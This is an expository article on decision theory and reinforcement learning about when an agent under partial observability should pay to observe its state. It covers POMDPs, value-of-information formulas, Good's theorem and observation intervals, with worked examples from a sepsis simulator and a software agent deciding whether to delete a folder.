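# When an agent should pay to observe before acting under partial observability

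## What does it mean for an agent to pay for an observation?

An agent, in decision theory and artificial intelligence, is anything that chooses actions to do well by some measure, such as a clinician, a robot or a computer program. Most agents act under partial observability, which means they cannot see everything that bears on their choice, but they can often pay to find out more. A clinician can order a laboratory test, a robot can switch on an accurate sensor that drains its battery, and a software agent can read a file or ask its user a question. An agent that never observes will sometimes act on a wrong guess, while one that observes before every action pays for much information that doesn't change what it does. The strategy with the lowest total cost probably lies between these extremes, as Hansen (1994) argued in *Cost-Effective Sensing During Plan Execution*, when most work on carrying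 out plans assumed one or the other.

### A patient and a blood test

In intensive care, laboratory tests can show quite accurately how a patient is doing, but each one takes labour and materials and burdens the patient, and repeated tests often provide no new information. So clinicians base treatment partly on what they know and partly on guesses. *Reinforcement Learning with State Observation Costs* (Nam, Fleming and Brunskill, 2021) models this situation with a small simulator of a patient with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Most of the terms needed here describe parts of that simulator.

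The *state* is everything about the world at a given moment that affects what happens next and how the step is scored. In the simulator, it consists of heart rate, blood pressure, oxygen concentration and glucose, each at one of a few coarse levels, which makes 720 possible states. A *control action* is a choice that affects the patient. The clinician can turn antibiotics, vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure) and ventilation on or off, so there are eight control actions. The *reward* is the number that scores each step. It is 1 if the patient goes home, 0 if the patient dies and 0.25 otherwise.

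A *paid observation* is an optional look at the state that lowers the agent's total score, and the *observation cost*, c, is the amount each look subtracts. The total score, or *return*, is the sum of rewards minus observation costs over the episode, usually discounted so that later amounts count for less. Nam and colleagues ran the simulator with costs of 0.05 and 0.1. If one step stands for one day, the higher cost is two-fifths of the reward for an ordinary day in hospital.

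A clinician who orders no test can still estimate the chance that a patient has an infection, perhaps at 30%. This estimate is the agent's *belief*, the probabilities it assigns to the states it might be in.

### The standard model

The usual mathematical home for such problems is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. Time runs in steps. At each step the agent acts and collects a reward, and the world moves to a new state with probabilities that depend only on the current state and the action (this is the "Markov" part). The agent then receives a signal, which may reveal a lot about the new state or very little. Avalos, Bargiacchi and colleagues, in *Online Planning in POMDPs with State-Requests*, trace the model to work by Karl Johan Åström in 1965. Formally it is a tuple, a list of parts, (S, A, P, R, Ω, O, γ):

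- S is the set of states and A the set of actions.
- P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a takes the world from state s to state s′.
- R(s, a) is the reward for taking action a in state s.
- Ω is the set of possible signals, and O(o | s′, a) is the probability of signal o when action a has led to state s′.
- γ, a number between 0 and 1, is the discount factor. A reward t steps ahead counts γᵗ times its face value.

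After each step the agent revises its belief b by Bayes' rule:

b′(s′) = η · O(o | s′, a) · Σₛ P(s′ | s, a) b(s)

The sum on the right applies the world's dynamics to the old belief. The factor O then raises the weight of states that make the signal likely and lowers the weight of the rest, and η rescales the result so that the probabilities add up to one. The belief holds everything in the agent's past that is useful for choosing actions, so a *policy*, the agent's rule for acting, can take the belief as its input instead of the full history.

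### Putting a price on looking

Nothing in a POMDP singles out looking as a separate choice. The active-measuring model does. Krale, Simão and Jansen (2023), in *Act-Then-Measure*, give a compact statement of the version in which observations contain no noise. Nam and colleagues had named that version the *action-contingent noiselessly observable MDP*, or ACNO-MDP. (An MDP, or Markov decision process, is the same kind of model with the state in plain view.)

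Each action is now a pair ⟨a, m⟩. The first part is the control action. The second is the choice to observe, m = 1, or not, m = 0, so the simulated clinician has sixteen options at each step instead of eight. If m = 1 the signal is the true new state. If m = 0 the signal is an empty symbol, ⊥, which is the same whatever the state. Looking costs C(1) = c, not looking costs C(0) = 0, and the agent tries to make the expected return as large as possible:

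E[ Σₜ γᵗ ( R(sₜ, aₜ) − C(mₜ) ) ]

Nam and colleagues write the cost as a negative number and add it, which comes to the same thing.

With signals this simple, the belief update splits into two easy cases. Suppose the agent does not look. Every state produces ⊥ with certainty, so the factor O equals one everywhere and drops out:

b′(s′) = Σₛ P(s′ | s, a) b(s)

If the agent doesn't look, it updates its old belief using only the transition probabilities. If it does look, the observation probability O is 1 for the state it sees and 0 for all others, so the new belief b′ puts probability 1 on that state.

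Some invented numbers show how the two cases work together. Suppose a patient is either infected or clear, and the clinician waits without treating. An infected patient is still infected the next day with probability 0.9, and a clear patient becomes infected with probability 0.1. A clinician who starts with a 30% belief in infection and orders no test moves to 0.9 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.34 the next day. If the clinician instead pays for a test and it comes back clear, the belief drops to zero. Without further tests, it then rises to 0.10 the next day, 0.18 the day after, and 0.244 the day after that. It continues toward 0.5, where the clinician knows only the long-run average.

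So the certainty an agent pays for is temporary, and how long it lasts depends on the randomness in P. In a deterministic world it lasts forever, and an agent that knows both the rules and its starting point has no reason to pay. Avalos and colleagues found that in many standard POMDP benchmarks, a single look at the state removes the uncertainty for good, which makes the question of when to look trivial, so they tested on tasks in which the uncertainty comes back.

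The two-case update has one gap, which is that it ignores the reward as evidence about the state. The agent in these models collects its reward whether or not it observes, and a reward that differs from state to state carries information about the state. For example, a clinician who sees the patient walk out of the door needs no blood test to know how things went. Ignoring this evidence is harmless where rewards arrive late or are similar across states, and questionable elsewhere.

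### Before the action or along with it

Papers on paid observation differ on when the agent receives the observation. In what Avalos and colleagues call a POMDP with state requests, the agent decides at each step whether to request the state, sees it immediately if it pays, and then picks a control action. A clinician who waits for a test result before treating a patient follows the same order.

In an ACNO-MDP, the agent chooses the treatment and the test together, and the test reveals the state that the treatment leads to. The test result can therefore improve only later treatments. Nam and colleagues' abstract describes an agent that observes "and then" acts, but in their formal definition, which their algorithms use, the observation reveals the next state.

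The order of acting and paying to observe matters less than it seems, provided the agent gets no free signals. Compare an agent that pays as it acts to learn the next state (the ACNO timing) with one that acts, waits a step and then pays to learn the current state. Both have the same information when they decide whether to pay, and both learn the same state before the next action. The second agent pays one step later, so a price of c in the first timing corresponds to c/γ in the second. The timings differ only at the two ends of an episode. The second agent can check the state before its first action, which the first agent cannot do, and the first agent gains nothing by paying on the last step. Paying to observe therefore makes no sense in a single-decision problem under the ACNO timing, because there is no later choice for the observation to inform.

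When an agent gets some observations for free, it matters when it must decide whether to request another. Avalos and colleagues describe a battery-powered robot with an imprecise, low-power sensor that is always on and an accurate one that uses too much power to run often. If the robot makes this decision just before it acts, it can read the imprecise sensor first and then decide whether it needs the accurate reading. If it had to request the accurate reading along with its previous move, it would have to decide before the imprecise reading arrived.

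### What makes the problem special

Both timings describe POMDPs. To write the state-request model as a POMDP, we split each step into a half-step for the request and a half-step for the control action, and discount each half-step by √γ. Two restrictions distinguish the model from a general POMDP.

In this setting, observing does not affect how the state changes. A patient's chances under a given treatment are the same whether or not the clinician orders the test, so P(s′ | s, ⟨a, 1⟩) = P(s′ | s, ⟨a, 0⟩). In a general POMDP, an agent may have to change the state in order to observe it, as when a robot drives round a corner to see what is there. Here the agent can judge an observation purely by the information it provides and its cost. Nam and colleagues also point out that whatever the agent learns about a treatment while observing remains true when it stops observing.

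The other restriction is that the agent can always pay c to learn the current state exactly. This limits how much partial observability can reduce its return. An agent that knows its starting state and pays at every step can act as well as one that observes every state for free, so its return is lower only by the total observation cost, Σₜ γᵗ c. The best policy does at least this well, and it cannot do better than the agent with free observations. In the sepsis simulator, with five steps and a cost of 0.1, the gap between the best policy and free observation is therefore at most 0.5. Krale and colleagues use the same reasoning in a proof about their own method. An ordinary POMDP offers no such guarantee, because its observations may stay noisy however much the agent pays.

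Real blood tests meet neither condition exactly, because they can return false positives and drawing blood can affect a very sick patient. The model is an idealisation, useful mainly because it isolates the decision to observe from everything else that makes POMDPs hard.

### Where the models came from

Raiffa and Schlaifer's *Applied Statistical Decision Theory* (1961) contains the oldest precursor of this problem, which involves only one decision. In the interview *The Early Statistical Years* (2008), Howard Raiffa recalls the book's central diagram as a tree with four moves: the decision maker chooses an experiment, chance produces a result, the decision maker chooses a final act, and chance reveals the true state of affairs. The experiments include a "null experiment", which means acting without gathering more information. This option is the direct forerunner of m = 0. Ronald Howard's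 *Information Value Theory* (1966) likewise calculates the value of information from the decision it will inform.

Medical diagnosis extends the tree to allow several observations before a single final action. In *Integrating Learning from Examples into the Search for Diagnostic Policies*, Bayer-Zubek and Dietterich (2011) consider a diagnostician who orders tests one at a time, choosing each based on the results so far, and then commits to a diagnosis. The diagnostician tries to keep the sum of test costs and misdiagnosis costs low.

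Deciding when to observe is harder once the world changes between observations. Valentina Bayer, who later published as Zubek, had already studied this case in *Approximation Algorithms for Solving Cost Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Bayer, 1999). She separated "world actions", which change the state and reveal nothing, from "observation actions", which reveal something and change nothing. Her model is broader than an ACNO-MDP because it offers many partial observations, and the agent sees the whole state only by paying for all of them. She also identified two separate problems, how to act when lost and how to avoid getting lost, and criticized existing approximate methods for addressing only the first. A year later, *A POMDP Approximation Algorithm That Anticipates the Need to Observe* (Bayer and Dietterich, 2000) addressed the second by planning as though the world became visible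 at every other step.

In recent work, the agent has to learn without knowing P and R in advance. *Active Measure Reinforcement Learning for Observation Cost Minimization* (Bellinger, Coles and colleagues, 2020) introduced the pairs of control action and measurement, allowed several kinds of measurement with different costs, and called rewards minus measurement costs the "costed return". Nam and colleagues followed in 2021 with the noiseless model and the first guarantees on how much experience an agent needs in it. The literature is scattered enough that they learned of the earlier papers by Zubek, Dietterich and Bellinger only after a conference had accepted their own. Control theorists have their own line of work, from Anderson and Friedman's 1977 study of optimal inspections to Reisinger and Tam's *Markov Decision Processes with Observation Costs* (2025).

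### What an AI agent pays

A software agent has many counterparts to the blood test. Suppose a user wants a program to repair a fault in a company's code. The state includes what the files contain, which version the servers are running and what repair the user would accept, and the program starts out unsure of all three.

Reading a file or running the existing tests uses compute and takes time. These observations fit the active-measuring model most closely, since a file normally shows exactly what it contains. The delay fits less well, because the model subtracts c and lets no time pass, while the world can change during a real observation. A patient can get worse while the laboratory works, and a colleague can change the code while the agent is reading it.

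Some observations, such as queries to a commercial database, also carry a fee. Fees are the easiest observation cost to state, and they can be subtracted directly from the return once someone has decided how much money a unit of reward is worth.

The third kind of cost is human attention. Avalos and colleagues name the human expert, alongside the precise sensor, as a source from which an agent can get the state at a cost, and Bellinger and colleagues mention earlier systems that incurred a cost each time they asked a person to supply the reward. But a person can't always provide perfect information. The user may misremember which version is running, or may not have decided what would count as a repair. The cost is also hard to quantify, because an interruption disrupts someone deep in other work more than someone waiting for the agent to finish. Since c must be in the same units as the reward,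 the designer has to work out how many units a minute of somebody's attention is worth.

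## How much is a single observation worth?

Once a designer has expressed the observation cost c in units of reward, the agent can compare it with the benefit of observing, measured in the same units. For a single decision, that benefit is the *value of information*, which is the expected reward from choosing after the observation minus the expected reward from choosing now.

Suppose a software agent clearing space on a company's server finds a folder that may be unused. Deleting the folder is worth +10 if nobody uses it and −100 if somebody does. Leaving it alone is worth 0. If p is the agent's probability that the folder is unused, deleting has an expected reward of 10p − 100(1 − p), or 110p − 100, which is zero at p = 10/11, about 0.909. The agent does better to delete the folder than to leave it alone only when p is above that value.

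### A check that is always right

At p = 0.9, deleting is worth 99 − 100 = −1, so an agent that has to choose now leaves the folder and gets 0. Suppose it can first run a check that is never wrong. With probability 0.9 it finds the folder unused, deletes it and gains 10. Otherwise it leaves the folder alone and gets 0. Its expected reward rises from 0 to 9, so the check is worth 9.

At p = 0.99, deleting without checking has an expected value of 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 100 = 8.9, so the agent would delete if it couldn't check. Checking first removes the 1% chance of losing 100, which raises the expected value to 0.99 × 10 = 9.9. The check is therefore worth 1.

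In general, for a belief b over states s and rewards R(s, a), the value of perfect information is

VPI(b) = Σₛ b(s) maxₐ R(s, a) − maxₐ Σₛ b(s) R(s, a)

The two terms differ only in the order of the sum and the maximum. The agent picks the best action for each state separately in the first term, but must pick one action for all states in the second.

For the folder, the formula gives 10p when p is below 10/11 and 100(1 − p) when p is above it. If the check costs 2, the agent should check when p is between 0.2 and 0.98, because both 10p and 100(1 − p) exceed 2 in that range. Without checking, it should leave the folder alone when p is below 0.2 and delete it when p is above 0.98.

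Clinicians call the two ends of this band thresholds. *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* describes the version that Pauker and Kassirer introduced for imperfect tests. At the "test threshold", a clinician is indifferent between ruling out a disease and ordering a test. At the higher "test-treatment threshold", the clinician is indifferent between testing and treating immediately.

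Howard's *Information Value Theory* asked the same question about a construction company bidding for a contract that goes to the lowest bidder. The company knows neither its own cost nor the lowest rival bid, and Howard asked what it should pay a clairvoyant to reveal one or the other. The answer can depend heavily on which one is revealed. In an invented example, the cost is equally likely to be anywhere between $0 and $1 million, the lowest rival bid is equally likely to be anywhere between $0 and $2 million, and the two are independent. Without further information, the company's best bid is $1.25 million, for an expected profit of about $281,000. Knowing the rival bid doubles that profit, while knowing its own cost adds only about $10,000. Knowing both adds about $302,000, which is about $10,000 more than the sum of the separate gains, so an agent can't value a set of observations by adding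 up their individual values.

Howard asked for a price, whereas the formula gives a gain in expected reward. The two are equal for an agent that values every dollar equally. For other agents, they can differ and even rank sources of information differently. According to *On the Value of Information Across Decision Problems*, the rankings always agree only if the agent's utility for money is linear or exponential. The active-measuring model subtracts c from the gain, which assumes that utility is linear.

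### A check that is sometimes wrong

Most checks can err. If O(o | s) is the probability of result o in state s, the agent expects to see o with probability P(o) = Σₛ b(s) O(o | s). After seeing it, the agent holds the belief bₒ(s) = b(s) O(o | s) / P(o), by Bayes' rule. Write V(b) = maxₐ Σₛ b(s) R(s, a) for the best expected reward at belief b. The value of the observation is then

VOI(b) = Σₒ P(o) V(bₒ) − V(b)

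To value an observation, the agent works out what it would do after each possible result, averages the rewards, and subtracts the reward it could expect without observing. Researchers start from the same formula when they have language models estimate the value of asking a user a question.

Suppose the folder check gives the right answer 90% of the time, whichever state the folder is in. At p = 0.9, the result is "unused" with probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. The agent's belief that the folder is unused then rises to 0.81/0.82, or about 0.988, and deleting has an expected reward of about 8.66. With probability 0.18, the result is "in use" and the belief falls to 0.5. Deleting would then have an expected reward of −45, so the agent leaves the folder. The check is therefore worth 0.82 × 8.66 = 7.1, compared with 9 for a perfect check.

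At p = 0.99, the same check is worth nothing because neither result would change the agent's action. An "unused" result strengthens the case for deleting the folder. An "in use" result lowers the belief to 0.099/0.108, or about 0.917, which is still above 0.909, so the agent deletes it either way.

| Probability unused | Best choice now | Worth of a perfect check | Worth of a 90% check |
|---|---|---|---|
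| 0.50 | leave (0) | 5 | 0 |
| 0.70 | leave (0) | 7 | 3.3 |
| 0.90 | leave (0) | 9 | 7.1 |
| 0.909 | either (0) | 9.1 | 7.3 |
| 0.95 | delete (4.5) | 5 | 3.55 |
| 0.98 | delete (7.8) | 2 | 0.82 |
| 0.99 | delete (8.9) | 1 | 0 |

At a cost of 2, the 90% check pays only between about 0.63 and 0.97. Errors narrow the band from both sides.

The 0.99 case also occurs in medicine. *Rational use of Xpert testing in patients with presumptive TB* compares two HIV-positive patients in Uganda who have suspected tuberculosis but no bacteria visible in their sputum under a microscope. A negative Xpert result would lead the doctor to withhold treatment from the patient with the lower probability of disease. The other patient's probability would stay above the treatment threshold even after a negative result, so the doctor should treat that patient without ordering the test.

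No observation of the folder's status can be worth more than a perfect check, which is worth 1 at p = 0.99. An agent can therefore calculate the value of perfect information first, which is easier because it requires no error rates, and skip any check that costs more than that value.

### Indifference and stakes

Both columns of values in the table peak at 0.909, where the agent is indifferent between deleting and leaving. At that point, a small change of belief in either direction can settle the choice. Farther away, a result helps only if it reverses the agent's existing preference, and the strength of that preference offsets part of the gain. *The Value of Information and Intensity of Preference* shows under quite general conditions that an information source is most valuable, in units of utility, when the decision maker is indifferent between the alternatives, and less valuable as the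 preference for one of them grows.

The point of indifference depends on the rewards and can be far from the point of greatest uncertainty. The agent is most uncertain about the folder at p = 0.5, but a perfect check there is worth only 5 because leaving the folder is clearly the safer choice.

The value of a check depends on the stakes as well as on the agent's uncertainty. Suppose the folder might hold the only copy of a customer database, so that deleting it by mistake loses 1,000 instead of 100. An agent that is 99% sure the folder is unused now expects 9.9 − 10 = −0.1 from deleting, and a perfect check is worth 9.9. If instead the server keeps a backup and a mistake loses only 1, an agent that is just 50% sure expects 4.5 from deleting and 5 with a perfect check, so the check is worth 0.5. If checking reduces the payoff by 2, only the agent that is 99% sure should check. The rule "check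 whenever you are less than 95% sure" would therefore be wrong in both cases.

One check can also inform several decisions. Suppose the agent must decide both whether to delete the folder and whether to keep paying for its backup. If neither choice affects the rewards of the other, the check is worth the sum of its values for the two decisions. *Adding Decision Problem Makes Information More Valuable* (2026) shows that every piece of information is worth at least as much in one decision problem as in another exactly when the first is equivalent to the second with a separate decision added. An agent that considers only its next decision when valuing a file read will undervalue a file that bears on several.

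### Information gain is a different quantity

Many systems choose observations by how much they reduce uncertainty. The usual measure of uncertainty is Shannon's *entropy*. For a yes-or-no question, entropy is 1 bit when the probability is 0.5 and falls to 0 when the answer is certain. An observation's *information gain* is the expected drop in entropy. Dennis Lindley proposed information gain as a criterion for comparing experiments, and *A model-based adaptive sampling framework for infectious disease surveillance* (2026) notes that he did not originally intend it as a measure of utility in a decision problem.

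For the folder, the two quantities can rank questions in opposite orders. Suppose the agent is at p = 0.9 and can ask one of two questions:

- Does the folder carry an "archived" tag? Half of unused folders have one, and no folder in use does.
- Does any program have a file open in the folder? This is true of half the folders in use and of no unused folder.

With probability 0.45, the agent finds a tag, knows the folder is unused and gains 10. If it finds no tag, its belief that the folder is unused drops to about 0.82, and it leaves the folder alone. Checking for a tag is therefore worth 0.45 × 10 = 4.5.

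With probability 0.05 the agent finds an open file and leaves the folder alone. Otherwise its belief rises to about 0.947 and deleting is worth about 4.21, so the open-file question is worth 0.95 × 4.21, or about 4. Its information gain is 0.186 bits, about twice the tag question's 0.093 bits, so an agent that maximised information gain would ask the open-file question even though the tag question is worth more.

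The ranking by value also depends on the agent's starting belief. At p = 0.95 the agent would delete without asking, so a warning is more useful to it than reassurance. The open-file question is then worth 2.5, compared with 0.25 for the tag.

Entropy is the right measure for one particular decision, in which the agent states a probability and its score is the logarithm of the probability it gave to the truth. The agent's expected gain in score from an observation then equals the information gain. José Bernardo showed in 1979 that, under mild conditions, a score for reported probabilities must be logarithmic if it rewards honesty and depends only on the probability given to what happened.

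Other decisions have their own measures of uncertainty. In *Quantifying Information and Uncertainty*, Frankel and Kamenica (2019) call a measure of uncertainty valid if it equals the expected loss from not knowing the state in some decision problem. For the folder, that measure is the value of perfect information, which peaks at 9.1 when p = 10/11 and falls on either side. At p = 0.9 it is 9. After the 90% check it averages 1.9, so the check is worth the difference, 7.1.

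So an agent that knows what it is deciding should use the measure specific to that decision. Entropy makes more sense when a scientist collects data before anyone has settled how it will be used, though even then it is one of many possible measures.

### Why free information never lowers expected reward

None of the values calculated so far is negative. The informal reason is that an agent can always ignore a result and do what it would have done anyway. The proof takes a few lines. Let

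f(a, o) = Σₛ b(s) O(o | s) R(s, a)

which is the part of action a's expected reward that comes from the cases in which the result is o. An agent that chooses now gets maxₐ Σₒ f(a, o), and one that looks first gets Σₒ maxₐ f(a, o). Let a₀ be the best action now. For every result o, the best action after seeing o does at least as well as a₀, so maxₐ f(a, o) ≥ f(a₀, o). Adding up over all results gives

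Σₒ maxₐ f(a, o) ≥ Σₒ f(a₀, o) = maxₐ Σₒ f(a, o)

The two sides are equal only if a₀ is still a best action after every possible result, as with the 90% check at p = 0.99.

Philosophers know this as Good's theorem, after a three-page note that I. J. Good published in 1967. Good was answering the philosopher A. J. Ayer, who had asked why a bettor should prefer a probability based on more evidence to one based on less, if each is correct relative to its own evidence. Neither man knew that the argument was older. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, finds a forerunner in a 1931 paper by the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson. Frank Ramsey had also sketched a proof in the 1920s, in a note unpublished in his lifetime.

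The theorem is about expectations, so a single look can still turn out badly. At p = 0.9, an agent with the 90% check has a 1% chance of deleting a folder that is in use. It would have avoided that loss of 100 by leaving the folder alone without looking. The expectation also uses the agent's own probabilities, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that looking will help an agent whose probabilities are badly wrong.

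David Blackwell had already proved a broader result that compares one observation with another. *Comparison of Experiments* (Blackwell, 1951) calls one experiment more informative than another if, in every decision problem, the decision maker can use it to achieve any pattern of expected losses that the other allows. Blackwell showed that this holds whenever someone could reproduce the second experiment by adding noise to the results of the first, without knowing the state. For example, a person with the perfect folder check can imitate the 90% check by reversing its answer one time in ten, so the perfect check is worth at least as much for every belief and every set of rewards. The 1951 paper proved the converse only for problems with two states. Others then extended the equivalence, and *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments* (Blackwell, 1953) gave a new proof that also covers experiments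 with infinitely many outcomes.

Good's theorem follows as a special case. An observation is worth at least as much as one that reveals nothing, because an agent can always ignore the result. But for most pairs of observations, neither is always worth more than the other. Adding noise can't turn the answer to the tag question into the answer to the open-file question, or vice versa, which is why their ranking could change between p = 0.9 and p = 0.95.

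### When looking first does make things worse

The proof assumes that looking does not change the state, the rewards or the available actions. Skyrms, in *The Value of Knowledge*, gives an example from an Abbott and Costello film that violates this assumption. Costello has to keep a match dry, and he checks that it is dry by lighting it, which uses it up.

Sometimes knowledge changes the reward. A reader choosing between a crime novel and a biography may prefer the novel for its suspense, and would lose that suspense by first reading a summary that names the murderer. Schwarz, in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, counts this as a case where the theorem is false. One can also keep the theorem by counting the lost suspense against looking, so that the summary is not free. An agent deciding whether to look will make the same choice under either description, provided it includes the loss in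 its calculation.

Information can hurt an agent when other people know the agent has it. Suppose a painting is worth either $0 or $100 to its seller, with equal probability, and $20 more than that to a buyer. If neither knows which, they can trade at $60 and each expects to gain $10. Now suppose the seller gets a free appraisal, and the buyer knows this but not the result. The buyer will refuse to pay $60, because the seller would accept that price only if the painting was worthless to the seller. They can still trade at $10 in that case, but the seller's expected gain falls from $10 to $5. A secret appraisal would have helped the seller, who could have kept a good painting and sold a worthless one for $60.

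Predictors cause a similar difficulty. In Newcomb's problem, an agent can take an opaque box alone or together with a clear box that holds $1,000. The opaque box holds $1,000,000 if a fairly reliable predictor expected the agent to take only that box, and nothing otherwise. Evidential decision theory, which ranks actions by how good the news of performing them would be, recommends taking only the opaque box. Skyrms adds a free look inside the opaque box before the choice and assumes the predictor is just as reliable for agents who look. An evidential agent who looked would take both boxes whatever it saw, which is evidence that the opaque box is empty, so it refuses the look. Schwarz constructs related cases against causal decision theory, which ranks actions by their effects.

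The proof also assumes that the agent will choose the best action after each result, which a program with a fixed rule may not do. Suppose a program deletes any folder that it believes is unused with probability 0.85 or more, although the best threshold for these rewards is 0.909. At p = 0.8 the program leaves the folder and gets 0. If it can first ask the open-file question for free, it finds no open file with probability 0.9. Its belief then rises to about 0.889 and it deletes the folder, for an expected reward of about −2.2. Averaged over both results, the answer lowers the program's expected reward by 2, even though it is free and truthful.

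Iqbal and Rainforth (2026), in *Designing Experiments for External Decision Makers*, work out when this can happen. They study experiments whose data will be used by someone other than the experimenter, such as a regulator who applies a test fixed in advance, or by a frozen prediction model. For a rule that depends only on the belief, they prove that more information never hurts in expectation if and only if the rule's expected loss is a concave function of that belief, meaning that its graph never dips below a straight line between two of its points. A rule that always picks the best action meets this condition. The 0.85 rule breaks it, because its expected loss jumps from 0 to 6.5 as the belief reaches the threshold, then falls as the belief rises further. An experimenter whose data will feed such a rule can have good reason to prefer less informative data.

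## How often should an agent observe when one decision follows another?

The agent with the folder made only one choice. Most agents keep acting, so an observation can inform more than the next choice. A clinician who learns today that a patient is infected can still use that result tomorrow, although it will be less reliable by then. A clinician who skips today's test can also order one tomorrow, so the choice is often between testing now and testing later.

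### Looking now or looking later

One equation can account for all of this. Take an agent that gets no free signals and can pay to see the exact state just before it acts. Let V(b) be the highest expected return it can get from belief b onward, after paying for observations. Let W(b) be the highest it can get if it acts now without looking:

W(b) = maxₐ [ Σₛ b(s) R(s, a) + γ V(b⁺ₐ) ]

Here b⁺ₐ is the belief after action a with no observation. The agent then chooses between acting without looking and paying c to act on the true state:

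V(b) = max { W(b), Σₛ b(s) W(s) − c }

W(s) is the value of W when the agent is certain that the state is s. An equation of this kind, which defines the value of a belief through the values of the beliefs that can follow it, is a *Bellman equation*. The difference between the two options is the *measuring value* of the observation:

M(b) = Σₛ b(s) W(s) − W(b) − c

The agent should look when M(b) is positive. If γ = 0, the future doesn't count, and M(b) reduces to the value of perfect information for a single decision, minus c.

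V(b⁺ₐ) includes the option to observe later, because it assumes that the agent will observe at the next step if that is best. Observing now can therefore be worth much more than c compared with never observing again, and still have a negative measuring value because observing at the next step would be better. If observations are noisy, the agent may want several before it acts, so Σₒ P(o) V(bₒ) replaces Σₛ b(s) W(s).

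If observations are exact, the belief depends only on the last state the agent saw and the actions it has taken since. Reisinger and Tam simplify this further by assuming that the agent repeats the same action until it observes again, as when a patient stays on one treatment between clinic visits. The belief then depends only on the last state seen, the current action and the number of steps since that observation. If the designer also sets a maximum wait, the Bellman equation has one unknown for each combination of these three, and a computer can solve it.

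### Open loop and closed loop

An agent that acts without using observations is acting in *open loop*, and one that updates its belief after each observation is acting in *closed loop*. Laouar, Ho and Sunberg (2026), in *Leveraging the Value of Information in POMDP Planning*, define a value for each. With d steps left, the open-loop value OL and the closed-loop value CL are

OL(b, d) = maxₐ [ r(b, a) + γ OL(b⁺ₐ, d − 1) ]

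CL(b, d) = maxₐ [ r(b, a) + γ Σₒ P(o | b, a) CL(b⁺ₐₒ, d − 1) ]

where r(b, a) is the expected reward at this step and b⁺ₐₒ is the belief after action a and signal o. Both values are zero when d = 0.

If observations are free, the closed-loop value is never lower. To see why, consider a plan that specifies an action after every possible series of signals. Its expected return is the average of its returns from each starting state, weighted by the belief, so it is linear in the belief. CL is the highest of these linear functions at each belief, so it is convex, meaning its graph never rises above a straight line between two of its points.

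By Jensen's inequality, the average of a convex function is at least as high as the function at the average. The beliefs that the agent might hold after the signal average out to b⁺ₐ, the belief it would hold without the signal. So

Σₒ P(o | b, a) CL(b⁺ₐₒ, d − 1) ≥ CL(b⁺ₐ, d − 1)

If CL is at least as high as OL with d − 1 steps left, the right-hand side is at least OL(b⁺ₐ, d − 1), so CL(b, d) ≥ OL(b, d). Since the two values are equal at d = 0, the inequality holds for every d by induction.

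This extends Good's theorem from one decision to many. An agent that pays for every observation gets the closed-loop value minus the fees, which may well be less than the open-loop value. But the agent can also observe at some beliefs and not at others. Laouar and colleagues let it ignore the next signal unless doing so would lose more than a fraction κ of the closed-loop value. They prove that the total loss is at most κ · Rₘₐₓ/(1 − γ) · (1 − γᵈ)/(1 − γ), where Rₘₐₓ is the size of the largest possible reward. Their observations are free, and the agent ignores some to save computing time. In the Bellman equation above, the agent makes a similar switch to save the price c.

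### How quickly knowledge goes stale

Suppose a hidden state has two possible values and flips with probability 0.1 at each step. The agent guesses the value at every step and earns 1 for each correct guess, but it doesn't see the reward. Before each guess, it can pay c to see the state.

The state changes with the same probabilities as the patient's infection in the earlier example, so the agent's chance of guessing it correctly again moves a fifth of the way towards 0.5 at each step. The guess made k steps after a look is right with probability (1 + 0.8ᵏ)/2, which gives 1, 0.9, 0.82, 0.756, 0.705, 0.664 and 0.631 for k = 0 to 6.

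An agent that looks every n steps expects n/2 + 2.5(1 − 0.8ⁿ) correct guesses between one look and the next. Without discounting, its average return per step is

A(n) = 0.5 + [ 2.5(1 − 0.8ⁿ) − c ] / n

| Steps between looks | c = 0.3 | c = 1 | c = 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.700 | 0.000 | −1.500 |
| 2 | 0.800 | 0.450 | −0.300 |
| 3 | **0.807** | 0.573 | 0.073 |
| 4 | 0.794 | 0.619 | 0.244 |
| 5 | 0.776 | 0.636 | 0.336 |
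| 6 | 0.757 | **0.641** | 0.391 |
| 7 | 0.739 | 0.639 | 0.425 |
| Never | 0.500 | 0.500 | **0.500** |

The agent should look every 3 steps when the cost of a look is c = 0.3, and every 6 steps when c = 1. A single look adds at most ½(1 + 0.8 + 0.64 + …) = 2.5 correct guesses over the whole future, so the agent should never look when c is 2.5 or more. At c = 1, never looking is better than looking at every step, but looking every sixth step is better than either, as Hansen had argued for plans in general.

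The agent can also find the best interval by comparing the probability that its next guess is right with the best average return. At c = 0.3, the best average return is 0.807. The guess two steps after a look is right with probability 0.82, so the agent should make it without looking again. The next guess would be right with probability only 0.756, so the agent should look first.

Two simpler rules err in opposite directions. A *myopic rule* judges an observation only by its effect on the very next decision. Here that effect is (1 − 0.8ᵏ)/2, which is always less than 0.5. At c = 0.3 the myopic agent waits five steps between looks and averages 0.776. At c = 1 it never looks, because it ignores the later guesses that a look would improve, and it averages 0.5 instead of 0.641.

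Another agent might count all those later guesses but ignore that it can look again. One step after a look, it calculates that a new look would add 2.5(1 − 0.8) = 0.5 correct guesses over all future steps. That is more than 0.3, so it looks at every step and averages only 0.7.

Reisinger and Tam solve a related maintenance problem. A machine's setting stays right with probability p at each step, and once wrong, it stays wrong until someone inspects the machine. With p = 0.9, c = 1 and no discounting, the best interval between inspections is 5 steps, almost the same as before. But inspections remain worthwhile up to a cost of 10 instead of 2.5, because an agent that never inspects this machine eventually earns nothing, while one that never observes the flipping state is still right half the time.

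### When the interval should change

A fixed interval works for the flipping state because every look leaves the agent in an equally good position. In most problems, what the agent sees should affect how long it waits before looking again. *When to look at a noisy Markov chain in sequential decision making* (Krishnamurthy, 2012) studies an agent that has to report when a process reaches a target state, such as a radar operator watching for a sudden manoeuvre by an aircraft. The agent is penalised for each noisy look, for a false alarm and for every step of delay. In one example, it can raise the alarm after any look or look again in 1, 3, 5 or 10 steps.

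Krishnamurthy proves that, under fairly broad conditions, the best interval between observations gets shorter as the agent becomes more confident that the process has reached its target. Frequent observations have little benefit while the target is still far off. The paper also gives an example that violates these conditions, in which the best interval no longer shrinks steadily.

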